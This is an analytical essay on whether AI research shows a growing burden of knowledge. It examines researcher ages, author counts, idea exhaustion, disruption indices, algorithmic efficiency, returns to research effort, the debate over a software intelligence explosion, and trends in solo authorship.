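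The average time could also rise without any field slowing down. The WIPO background paper cites research by Michele Pezzoni and colleagues, who find that technologies with more scientific content are slower to take off but eventually have more influence. If companies move from simple mechanical products to biotechnology, the average product will take longer to develop even if neither kind of work slows down.

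The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the innovation lag has generally lengthened or shortened, although Lynn's figures once seemed to show that it had shortened. A growing burden of knowledge would not necessarily change the lag, because people who have already finished their training can develop the latest discoveries while students are still learning.

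## Do the people, teams and ideas of AI research show the same signs?

Researchers can test most ideas in artificial intelligence (AI) on a computer, without the clinical trials or growing seasons that slow other fields. If AI researchers still start later, work in larger teams, specialize more narrowly and produce fewer new ideas, slow testing is unlikely to be the reason.

### How old are the people behind major advances?

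There seem to be no systematic figures on the ages of people who made major AI advances, or of staff at the leading AI companies. Individual cases have to do instead. The table gives the age each person reached in the year of publication:

| Advance | Year | Ages of some of the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, a way of training neural networks | 1986 | David Rumelhart 44, Geoffrey Hinton 39 |
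| A convolutional network that reads handwritten digits | 1989 | Yann LeCun 29 |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM), a network for speech and text | 1997 | Sepp Hochreiter 30, Jürgen Schmidhuber 34 |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network | 2012 | Ilya Sutskever 26, Hinton 65 |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 2016 | David Silver 40 |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | 2021 | John Jumper 36, Demis Hassabis 45 |

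These ages average 39, while Nobel laureates who did their prize-winning work after 1985 were on average 45 to 50 at the time, depending on the science. But the AI average would fall to 36 without Hinton in 2012, and a different choice of advances could easily raise it.

Some contributors had little formal training. Aidan Gomez was an undergraduate intern when he co-wrote the 2017 paper on the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Alec Radford, who led the writing of OpenAI's first GPT paper, had no doctorate. But Noam Shazeer, who also co-wrote the Transformer paper, had first joined Google in 2000, 17 years before it was published.

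AI's contributors may also be young because the field has grown so fast. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024, while the number of authors per paper roughly tripled. These figures imply about 150 times as many author names, or a doubling every five years. If the number of researchers grew at that pace, at least half of them would have joined in the previous five years. By the logic of Jones's weighted lottery, a field with so many newcomers would produce many young discoverers even if it took as long to learn as physics.

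### Do AI papers have more authors?

AI research teams have grown, but no faster than those in computer science generally. The average paper on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, had 2.53 authors in 2000 and 4.32 in 2024, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025). That is a rise of 71 percent. For all of computer science, Cunningham and colleagues find a rise from 2.6 to 4.6 authors, or 77 percent.

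The timing in NLP does not suggest a steady accumulation of knowledge. The average hardly changed between 2012 (3.19) and 2018 (3.24), while neural networks were replacing older methods. It then rose by a third in six years as large language models became dominant. Neural networks may have caused the pause by making older knowledge unnecessary, much as quantum mechanics seems to have done in physics. The later rise could come from a growing burden of knowledge or from the extra labour of building larger models.

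Landmark papers show how much that labour matters. Some of them introduce an idea, while others report on a large system:

| Year | Paper | Mainly about | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | An idea and a system | 3 |
| 2015 | ResNet, a way to train very deep networks | An idea | 4 |
| 2017 | Transformer | An idea | 8 |
| 2020 | Denoising diffusion, a way to generate images | An idea | 3 |
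| 2020 | GPT-3, a language model | A system | 31 |
| 2022 | PaLM, a language model | A system | 67 |
| 2023 | Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer | An idea | 2 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5, a family of models | A system | More than 3,000 |

The idea papers show no upward trend, though eight hand-picked papers can't rule one out. Reports on systems now resemble papers from particle accelerators, with long lists of people who collected data, ran computers and tested safety. A team of two can publish a new network design, but it also relies on chips and software that thousands of others built.

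Even a moderately sized team may need its members more because there is a lot of work than because the work requires a wide range of knowledge. A footnote in the Transformer paper describes who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed the central idea, Shazeer proposed several key components, and others wrote code and tried out variants. Some of them contributed different expertise, as with the microprocessor, but in much of the project several people shared similar work.

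Reports with very long author lists can also distort average team size. If 1,000 papers have five authors each, adding one with 3,000 authors raises the average to about eight. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that AI preprints from industry averaged about 4.6 authors in 2021 and more than 8 in 2024, while academic teams grew only modestly. The amount a researcher must learn is unlikely to have risen that fast in three years.

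### Are AI researchers becoming more specialised?

Jones measured specialisation by how often solo inventors changed field. The closest evidence for AI comes from Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They labelled each of 3.7 million computer scientists, year by year, as working on AI, systems or theory, whichever made up the largest share of that person's papers. Of the 918,862 changes of label, 54 percent were moves into AI.

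So many arrivals suggest that outsiders can still learn enough AI to publish in it. But most of these people write with others, so a change of label may reflect a co-author's expertise. Jones avoided this problem by studying solo inventors. A networking specialist who uses a neural network on an old problem may also appear to have moved into AI.

Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant as mid-career, with the chance of moving into AI peaking at "age 31.8". However, they count age from a person's first publication, so someone who first published at 25 would be almost 57 at the peak. Errors in the author records may have raised the figure, because two people with the same name can look like one person with a long career who changed field. In a check of 100 authors, the records were right for 96. The figure is therefore poor evidence about when people retrain, and it does not directly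 measure the age at which they make advances.

Reviewers of AI papers have become less confident in their judgments, which could be a sign of narrower expertise. In 73,089 reviews from 45 conferences, average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues suggest that there are more inexperienced reviewers, that AI methods appear in papers outside reviewers' expertise, and that organisers find it harder to match papers to experts. The changing mix of conferences may also have contributed, since all the reviews before 2021 come from ICLR and most of the other conferences enter the data only in 2023 or later. Lu and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale, but reviewers at different conferences may still use it differently.

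The acronyms in AI papers are another possible sign of fragmentation. Rangarajan and Krishnan find that about 89 percent of the acronyms in NeurIPS titles and abstracts appear fewer than ten times, compared with 79 percent across science. Small groups may be developing terms that outsiders don't know, or authors may simply be naming every system they build.

By a standard formula, the abstracts have also become harder to read, which would add to newcomers' work. But the formula is based only on the length of sentences and words. When Rangarajan and Krishnan had six language models rate the same abstracts, the ratings stayed about level until 2022 and then improved.

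None of this evidence follows the breadth of individual AI researchers over time, so it remains unclear whether they are specialising more.

### Do breakthroughs use up new ideas?

Lu and colleagues also offer the most direct evidence that AI research is running short of ideas. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers were spread across keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly everything. It stayed at about 0.26 for decades, then rose to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017.

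An invented example shows how large this change is. If 100 papers are split 10, 20, 30 and 40 across four topics, the Gini coefficient is 0.25. If the split becomes 8, 16, 28 and 48, it is 0.33. The most popular topic has grown noticeably, but the other three remain.

The figure covers all of computer science, so it doesn't show that AI itself has narrowed. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 percent to more than 55 percent over the same eight years. That growth could explain much of the concentration, even if AI research stayed as varied as before. Lu and colleagues connect the change to the Transformer, but the paper introducing it appeared in mid-2017, too late to influence most of that year's research. If the change began in 2017, the broader spread of neural networks is a likelier cause.

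To track ideas, Lu and colleagues count nouns. A noun is "stable" in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It counts as a new idea the first time this happens, and as a dead one after three years without being stable. Then:

share of new ideas = nouns that are stable for the first time / all stable nouns

This share jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and fell back each time. The number of living ideas rose to a higher level with each breakthrough, then dropped below a fitted growth curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues argue that a bigger breakthrough attracts more of the field's attention, which leaves fewer different ideas to combine into the next one.

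This differs from both fishing out and the burden of knowledge, because good ideas may remain within reach while too few people work on them.

The claim that each decline is steeper rests on very little data. The fitted curve has six adjustable numbers, and the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, has only six yearly figures, so the curve could fit almost any six points. Whether a noun is stable in 2024 also depends on how many papers use it in 2025, and the data come from a December 2025 snapshot, before the database could have added all of that year's papers. The missing papers would make ideas seem to disappear in the most recent figures. Lu and colleagues accept that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion.

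### Do fewer new nouns mean fewer advances?

Many advances in AI are named with old words, such as "attention", "diffusion" and "agent", so a count of new single nouns could miss them. Lu and colleagues get similar results with phrases, which would include a term like "diffusion model". But counting phrases still doesn't measure whether an idea matters, because a model a thousand times larger may need no new words, and a fashionable product name may quickly appear in ten papers.

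A falling share of new nouns can also hide a constant supply. If 500 new nouns appear each year while the stable vocabulary grows from 10,000 to 20,000, the share falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. (This does not explain the drop in the number of living ideas, which is a count and not a share.)

The best evidence against equating new nouns with advances comes from Lu and colleagues themselves, who repeated their analysis in structural biology. The AI system AlphaFold had made it possible to predict the shape of almost any protein. AlphaFold earned a Nobel Prize, but the burst of new nouns that followed it was much weaker than the one that followed an earlier advance in microscopy. AlphaFold mainly revived old ideas, because biologists could return to proteins whose structures they had been unable to determine.

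AI research may also progress mostly without radical novelty. Wang, Maynard and colleagues (2024) find in *Knowledge Combination Analysis Reveals That Artificial Intelligence Research Is More Like "Normal Science"* that AI papers combining existing knowledge in highly conventional ways have the greatest scientific impact. Language models improved rapidly after 2022, just as fewer new nouns were apparently appearing. Researchers in a narrower field could still have trouble finding a successor to the Transformer, but the noun counts do not show that progress has slowed.

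### Are AI papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

The disruption index uses citations to estimate whether new work replaces the work it built on. Studies that apply it to AI research appear to conflict. Wu and colleagues cite one study in which the disruptiveness of AI papers fell from 1950 to 2014 and then rose, and another, by Likun Cao and Xintong Cai (2026), which found that disruptiveness declined over two decades in nearly every category of AI patent.

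The reported rise in the disruptiveness of AI papers may be a mistake. Wu and colleagues quote the original study, Tang, Li and Yi's *Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), as finding "startling upward trends" in disruptiveness. But in the study's abstract, those words describe affiliation diversity, the variety of institutions behind a paper. If the inventory confused the two, AI is no longer one of the exceptions that Wu and colleagues cite in defence of the index.

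Other evidence on papers is mixed. Two more studies in the inventory, one of which scored the content of papers instead of their citations, found that AI papers were becoming less disruptive. The HKU student project *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research* scored 16,202 papers from four leading AI conferences and found that disruptiveness fell in 2021, then rose through 2023 and 2024. The end of that rise is the least reliable part because the newest papers had little time to collect citations. Shorter reference lists may also have contributed to the rise, since they tend to raise the score. At NeurIPS, reference lists grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022, then shrank to 55 by 2024.

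Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues followed 143,000 AI researchers and found that those who left universities for companies went on to publish less disruptive work. The reasons might be unrelated to the burden of knowledge, since companies may steer researchers towards products or keep their most original results secret.

The average disruptiveness of patents can fall while the number of breakthroughs grows. US AI patents rose from 5,201 in 2012 to 29,624 in 2023, according to PatentWorld's *The growth of AI-related patenting activity in the United States*. The share of highly disruptive patents could therefore have fallen by more than four-fifths without their number falling. Across all technologies, the number of highly disruptive patents rose most strongly after 2008, according to Macher and colleagues' *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023).

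The result also depends on which patents count as AI. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of research by Hanming Fang and colleagues, says the US patent office's own classifier finds fewer than 40 percent of AI patents, and that nearly 60 percent of the patents it flags are not for AI. Any study that relied on this classifier would mostly measure trends in other technologies.

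A decline in the average disruptiveness of AI patents is plausible, and the evidence for a rebound in AI papers is weak. We can't infer much about the burden of knowledge from either result, because growing numbers of minor patents and a shift to industry could also lower the average.

### From first paper to wide use

AI ideas seem to reach the public faster than they used to:

| Idea | First paper | Wide use | Years |
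|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | Google photo search, 2013 | 24 |
| LSTM | 1997 | Google voice search, 2015 | 18 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | Image generators, 2022 | 7 |
| Transformer | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |

This list has the same bias as Lynn's 20 innovations, because a recent idea can appear in it only if it succeeded quickly. The convolutional network had 37 years to reach wide use by 2026, while the Transformer had only nine. Each of the four ideas took between 55 and 65 percent of its available time to reach wide use, so the bias alone would produce about the same apparent acceleration.

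The comparison also depends on which dates are used. Banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques by the mid-1990s, so the wait for a working product was about seven years, not 24. Google was using a Transformer in its search engine by 2019, two years after the paper. If the wait is measured to the first product, the two ideas differ by about five years instead of 19.

*Research on the Relationship between the Disruptiveness of Scientific Papers and Their Technological Impact* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger sample, linking more than 680,000 AI papers to the patents that cite them. More disruptive papers were more likely to be cited in patents and were cited sooner. But the study compares papers with each other, so it doesn't show whether the typical time from publication to patent citation has changed.

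### Why might AI escape the burden?

AI's youth as a field only partly explains why some contributors had short training. AI has been a named field since 1956, although neural networks have dominated it only since the 2010s. If AI had escaped the burden of knowledge only because there was little to learn, signs of that burden should appear as the field matures. Teams in AI have grown, but so have teams in almost every other field.

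Fast testing could explain only part of the short wait for products. Someone with a new idea for a small network can often find out within days whether it works. This was also true in the 1990s, yet convolutional networks took more than two decades to spread because they needed faster chips and large collections of labelled images. Fast testing is also less of an advantage with the largest models, which now take months and a great deal of money to train.

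The replacement of old knowledge better explains how undergraduates and people without doctorates could contribute. Once neural networks could learn to recognise images from examples, newcomers no longer needed to master the hand-designed methods that earlier specialists had spent years refining. Lu and colleagues' noun counts seem to contradict this, because they show fewer ideas disappearing from AI than from the rest of computer science. But a noun can keep appearing in ten papers a year long after most researchers have stopped needing to know what it means.

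If the replacement of old approaches by new ones is the reason, researchers' training times and team sizes should rise while one approach lasts, then stop rising or fall when another takes over. Team sizes in NLP loosely fit this pattern, since they stopped growing from 2012 to 2018 and have grown since. Comparable figures on the ages of AI researchers would be a stronger test, because the extra labour of building large models can enlarge a team but should not delay the start of its members' careers.

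## Does AI progress demand ever more research effort?

AI papers have more authors than they used to, and companies have put far more money and computing power into AI research. Economists can test whether each unit of that effort achieves less than before by measuring research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues did for computer chips.

The usual measure of AI progress is algorithmic progress, the fall in the computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If training a model to a given standard took 1,000 chips running for a month last year and takes 500 of the same chips running for a month today, efficiency has doubled. Gains from faster chips or from using more chips don't count. Despite the name, most estimates include gains from better training data.

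### How fast does efficiency improve?

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to the results of 230 language models and found that efficiency roughly triples every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at the same figure from prices. It tracks how quickly the cost of achieving a given test score fell among models that anyone can download, then removes the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware.

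Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* draws trend lines through the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power so far. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He now guesses 10-fold a year and gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

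Companies rarely reveal how much computing power they use for training, so a trend line may depend on a handful of models. Ho's extreme example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after a rival model, Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly but used roughly a fifth of the computing power for training. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 240 million times a year. The 2024 study also assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, which could make its estimate too high or too low.

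Catching up is also easier than leading, because a company can train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its computing budget. Estimates usually count only the small model's training, so they record a large gain in efficiency that was possible only because somebody had already trained the large model. The 60-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to progress at the frontier. But Ho points out that some studies try to exclude such copies and still find very fast progress.

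### A few ideas that pay off at scale

Algorithmic efficiency in AI may be able to rise quickly without a steady supply of new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tries to identify the innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers removed the modern components of a small Transformer one at a time to measure how much more computing power it needed without each one. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, improved it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, so the gains partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations they could not test, they estimated a total improvement of less than 100-fold.

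Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. They extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets |
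|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

An idea of this kind can look like new progress for years after its discovery. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a $1 million training run, four times as efficient at $10 million and eight times at $100 million. A company that raises its budget tenfold every two years will see efficiency double every two years, even if its researchers never have another idea.

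The measured rate then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger "mixture-of-experts" models, which are Transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows about 63 percent a year. But they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so their efficiency doesn't grow relative to that baseline.

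If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from AI researchers' work actually comes from larger training budgets. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with about 20 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, but warned that this might be too low if the design also made it easier to use more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues put its share at 72 percent.

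The Transformer's growing advantage is well supported at the sizes tested, but the 352-fold figure is much less certain. The LSTM training runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of a 2023 budget, so a small error in the slope would change the figure greatly. Ho also objects that models improved in the year to early 2026 with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

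### How fast does research effort grow?

Research effort in AI consists of people and the computing power they use for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the two could be strong complements, in which case a shortage of either would hold back progress.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing power grows about 4-fold a year at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include computing power for serving customers and for the final training of models. Companies seldom disclose how much they spend on computing power for experiments, the figure that matters most here.

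An invented example shows how to combine output and effort. Suppose that efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles:

| Year | Efficiency | Research effort | Gain over the next year | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3-fold | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3-fold | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 3-fold | 0.25 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 3-fold | 0.125 |

Research productivity halves every year, although the pace of progress never slackens. For chips, it took about a decade to halve. But efficiency in this example also improves far faster than chips did, so a fairer comparison is how many times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort:

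returns to research effort = doublings of efficiency per year / doublings of effort per year

Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so the returns are 1.6. Returns are the inverse of θ, the measure of diminishing returns in Bloom and colleagues' equation. Their figures imply returns of about 5 for chips (θ = 0.2) and 0.4 for the whole US economy (θ = 2.5).

For AI, the answer changes drastically with the inputs:

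| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effort grows 25% a year | Effort doubles | Effort quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

It is unclear which column is closest to the truth, because counting only staff leaves out experiments, while total spending on computing power includes a lot that isn't research. But even the middle column has values above and below 1.

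### Why a ratio of one matters

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each advance then adds to the effort behind the next one, while the remaining ideas get harder to find. If the returns to effort are above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, whereas returns below 1 make each doubling take longer.

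With the equation from the chip study, and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the next three would take:

| Returns to research effort | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 9.3 months | 7.1 months | 5.5 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 20.2 months |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that the equation predicts infinite efficiency in under four and a half years. That is impossible, so some limit outside the equation would have to slow the growth, but efficiency could improve enormously first. People call this a software intelligence explosion. Chips had higher returns but never set off anything similar, because transistors couldn't replace the engineers who designed them.

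*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways of estimating these returns. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, summarises its results for software as about 1.25 across areas such as computer vision and computer chess. This is above 1, but not by a reassuring margin, because the choice of inputs and outputs can change the result so much.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They also point out that existing estimates assume efficiency only triples each year. In the example with doubling effort, replacing the 3-fold annual gain with Ho's guess of 10-fold would raise the returns from 1.6 to 3.3.

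Ho accepts this correction but thinks the results of Gundlach and colleagues point in the opposite direction. If much of the gain came from enlarging training runs, the estimates attribute to research effort some progress that more researchers could not have achieved on a fixed number of chips. After weighing both, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within one year at about 15 percent.

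The simple calculation also assumes that researchers can all work usefully at once. In a report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that millions of AI researchers might still make slow progress if nobody can divide up their work and combine the results. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which additional research effort had fairly strong diminishing returns, partly because people duplicate each other's work.

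### Would AI researchers run out of computing power?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't increase the supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how far researchers' labour can replace experiments. Extra researchers might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, or they might all end up waiting for chips.

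Whitfill and Wu use data on what four companies bought between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly companies shift from labour to computing power when wages rise relative to the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power can largely replace each other. If it is below 1, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

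Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power goes with about 28 percent more computing power per employee.

But the leading models also grew, so researchers needed to run larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeat the analysis using the number of experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and σ drops to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

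If σ is above 1, progress can feed on itself whenever the returns to effort are above 1. If σ is below 1, progress on a fixed number of chips can accelerate without limit only if each advance makes the next proportional gain easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible because it would mean that even a fixed number of human researchers could accelerate progress without limit.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both use only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing power went to research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, yet the result near zero depends on that number. Whitfill and Ho have since argued, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*,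 that better evidence will have to come from experiments, such as restricting researchers' computing power and measuring how much their progress slows.

### What the speed-up at Anthropic adds

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, came closer to a test in 2026, when it spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. Its main estimate, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

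In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that this rules out the strictest bottleneck, in which experiments are the only constraint. AI had greatly increased the supply of research labour while computing power kept growing at its old rate, so under that bottleneck the added labour should have made almost no difference. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later.

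Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses this model:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stayed the same, but only twice as much if computing power doubled too. Allowing for such an increase in computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The increase would also weaken Davidson's argument, because labour would not have been the only input to surge.

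In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra labour the speed-up would require. Models also improve through larger training runs, but the growth of those runs did not accelerate, so algorithmic progress had to become perhaps two to three times as fast to make up the difference. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour increased, labour had to multiply by the square of that factor, or four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is about a tenfold increase in labour.

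On these figures, ten times the labour produced twice the progress. Cotra's calculation assumes that ideas get harder to find, so the sharply diminishing returns it implies can't be evidence that they do. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold increase in what they can do, which fits the calculation but is hard to check.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The speed-up is good evidence that σ isn't zero, but outsiders can't yet use it to work out the returns to effort.

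### Tasks that double in length about every four months

The clearest evidence that AI is improving quickly comes from a different METR project, which measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, roughly a 7-fold increase each year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that rapid improvement was continuing.

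The trend seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves are less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The pace of AI progress depends on both research effort and research productivity, so fast progress doesn't show that ideas are easy to find. If time horizons keep doubling every 4.3 months while effort quadruples each year, research productivity falls by three-quarters a year. If effort were constant, the same trend would mean that research productivity was steady.

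Larger training runs can also lengthen time horizons without new ideas. The computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that advances at the frontier come mainly from this growth, and only modestly from algorithmic progress that all developers share.

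Doublings of AI's time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10-fold increases. Dividing doublings of the time horizon by doublings of effort would therefore give a number with no consistent meaning.

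The trend may also exaggerate progress in research as a whole, since it comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's records of its own research work. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed. Companies have aimed much of their training at programming and mathematics, so progress per unit of effort is probably greater there than elsewhere.

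### Is AI another Moore's law?

So far, AI looks like a much faster version of the chip industry. Research effort has risen steeply, and progress has stayed rapid and perhaps even accelerated. Research effort on chips took 43 years to rise 18-fold, whereas Anthropic's yearly spending on computing power, most of which may not be for research, has risen about 90-fold since 2023.

Companies cannot keep increasing their research effort at this rate for long. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing power, and three more years of fourfold annual growth would take that to about $2.5 trillion. If AI progress, like chip progress, demands ever more research effort, it should slow when budgets stop growing so quickly.

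Unlike chips, AI can do some of the research needed to improve it, and the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that it has begun to do so. But this happened while computing budgets were still growing rapidly, so it doesn't show that AI research could keep up its pace without that growth. If progress stayed just as fast for several years after computing budgets levelled off, that would be much stronger evidence that AI progress no longer requires ever more effort.

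## Can AI lift the burden of knowledge?

An AI system that supplies expertise on demand should let people use knowledge they have never learned. One researcher should be able to do what used to take several specialists, so teams should shrink and individuals should take on a wider range of problems. Newcomers should also need less training before they contribute.

Suppose each researcher in a field knows a quarter of it, so carrying out an idea takes a team of four. If AI can do the work for half of the field, two researchers are enough, although neither knows any more than before. But in Jones's model, smaller teams alone don't raise growth, so AI helps only if it also gives narrow specialists more or better ideas. In practice, teamwork takes time, so smaller teams would probably help a little anyway.

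### Are more researchers working alone?

Matsui looked for an effect on teams by counting papers with a single author. The data cover more than 300 million works in 26 fields from 1990 to 2025, and the main results use the 126 million that appeared in journals or conference proceedings. The share of solo papers had been falling for decades. Matsui defines the trend break as the yearly change in this share in 2022–2025 minus the yearly change in 2018–2021. If the share fell by 1 percentage point a year in the earlier period and rose by 0.5 points a year in the later one, the trend break would be +1.5 points.

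The break is positive in 23 of the 26 fields and statistically significant in 22. A positive break can mean only that the share of solo papers is falling more slowly, but in 11 fields the share rose after 2022. When Matsui runs the same test on earlier years, the share never rises in more than three fields.

| Field | Trend break (percentage points per year) |
|---|---|
| Engineering | +2.5 |
| Business, management and accounting | +1.9 |
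| Mathematics, decision sciences, psychology, computer science | About +1.7 |
| Physics and astronomy | 0.0 |
| Chemistry | −0.1 |
| Arts and humanities | −0.5 |

This is roughly the order we would expect if AI were replacing co-authors. It can write, program and run statistical tests, but it cannot operate a chemist's equipment. In the arts and humanities, most people already wrote alone, so there were few co-authors to replace.

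The figure for engineering is misleading. Individual engineers became no more likely to write alone, and the break shrinks to +0.65 among journals and conferences that the database covered throughout. Across all fields, continuously covered publications account for about three-quarters of the papers, and in them the decline in solo authorship slowed sharply but did not reverse. The evidence that the decline stopped, or nearly stopped, is therefore stronger than the evidence that solo authorship is recovering.

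Matsui also followed individual authors. Before 2022, a researcher's chance of publishing at least one solo paper in a given year was falling by about 0.9 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped or reversed, even after Matsui adjusted for field, experience, citations and output. The change was at least as strong among researchers who had published only with coauthors for many years, so researchers who always preferred to work alone do not account for all of it.

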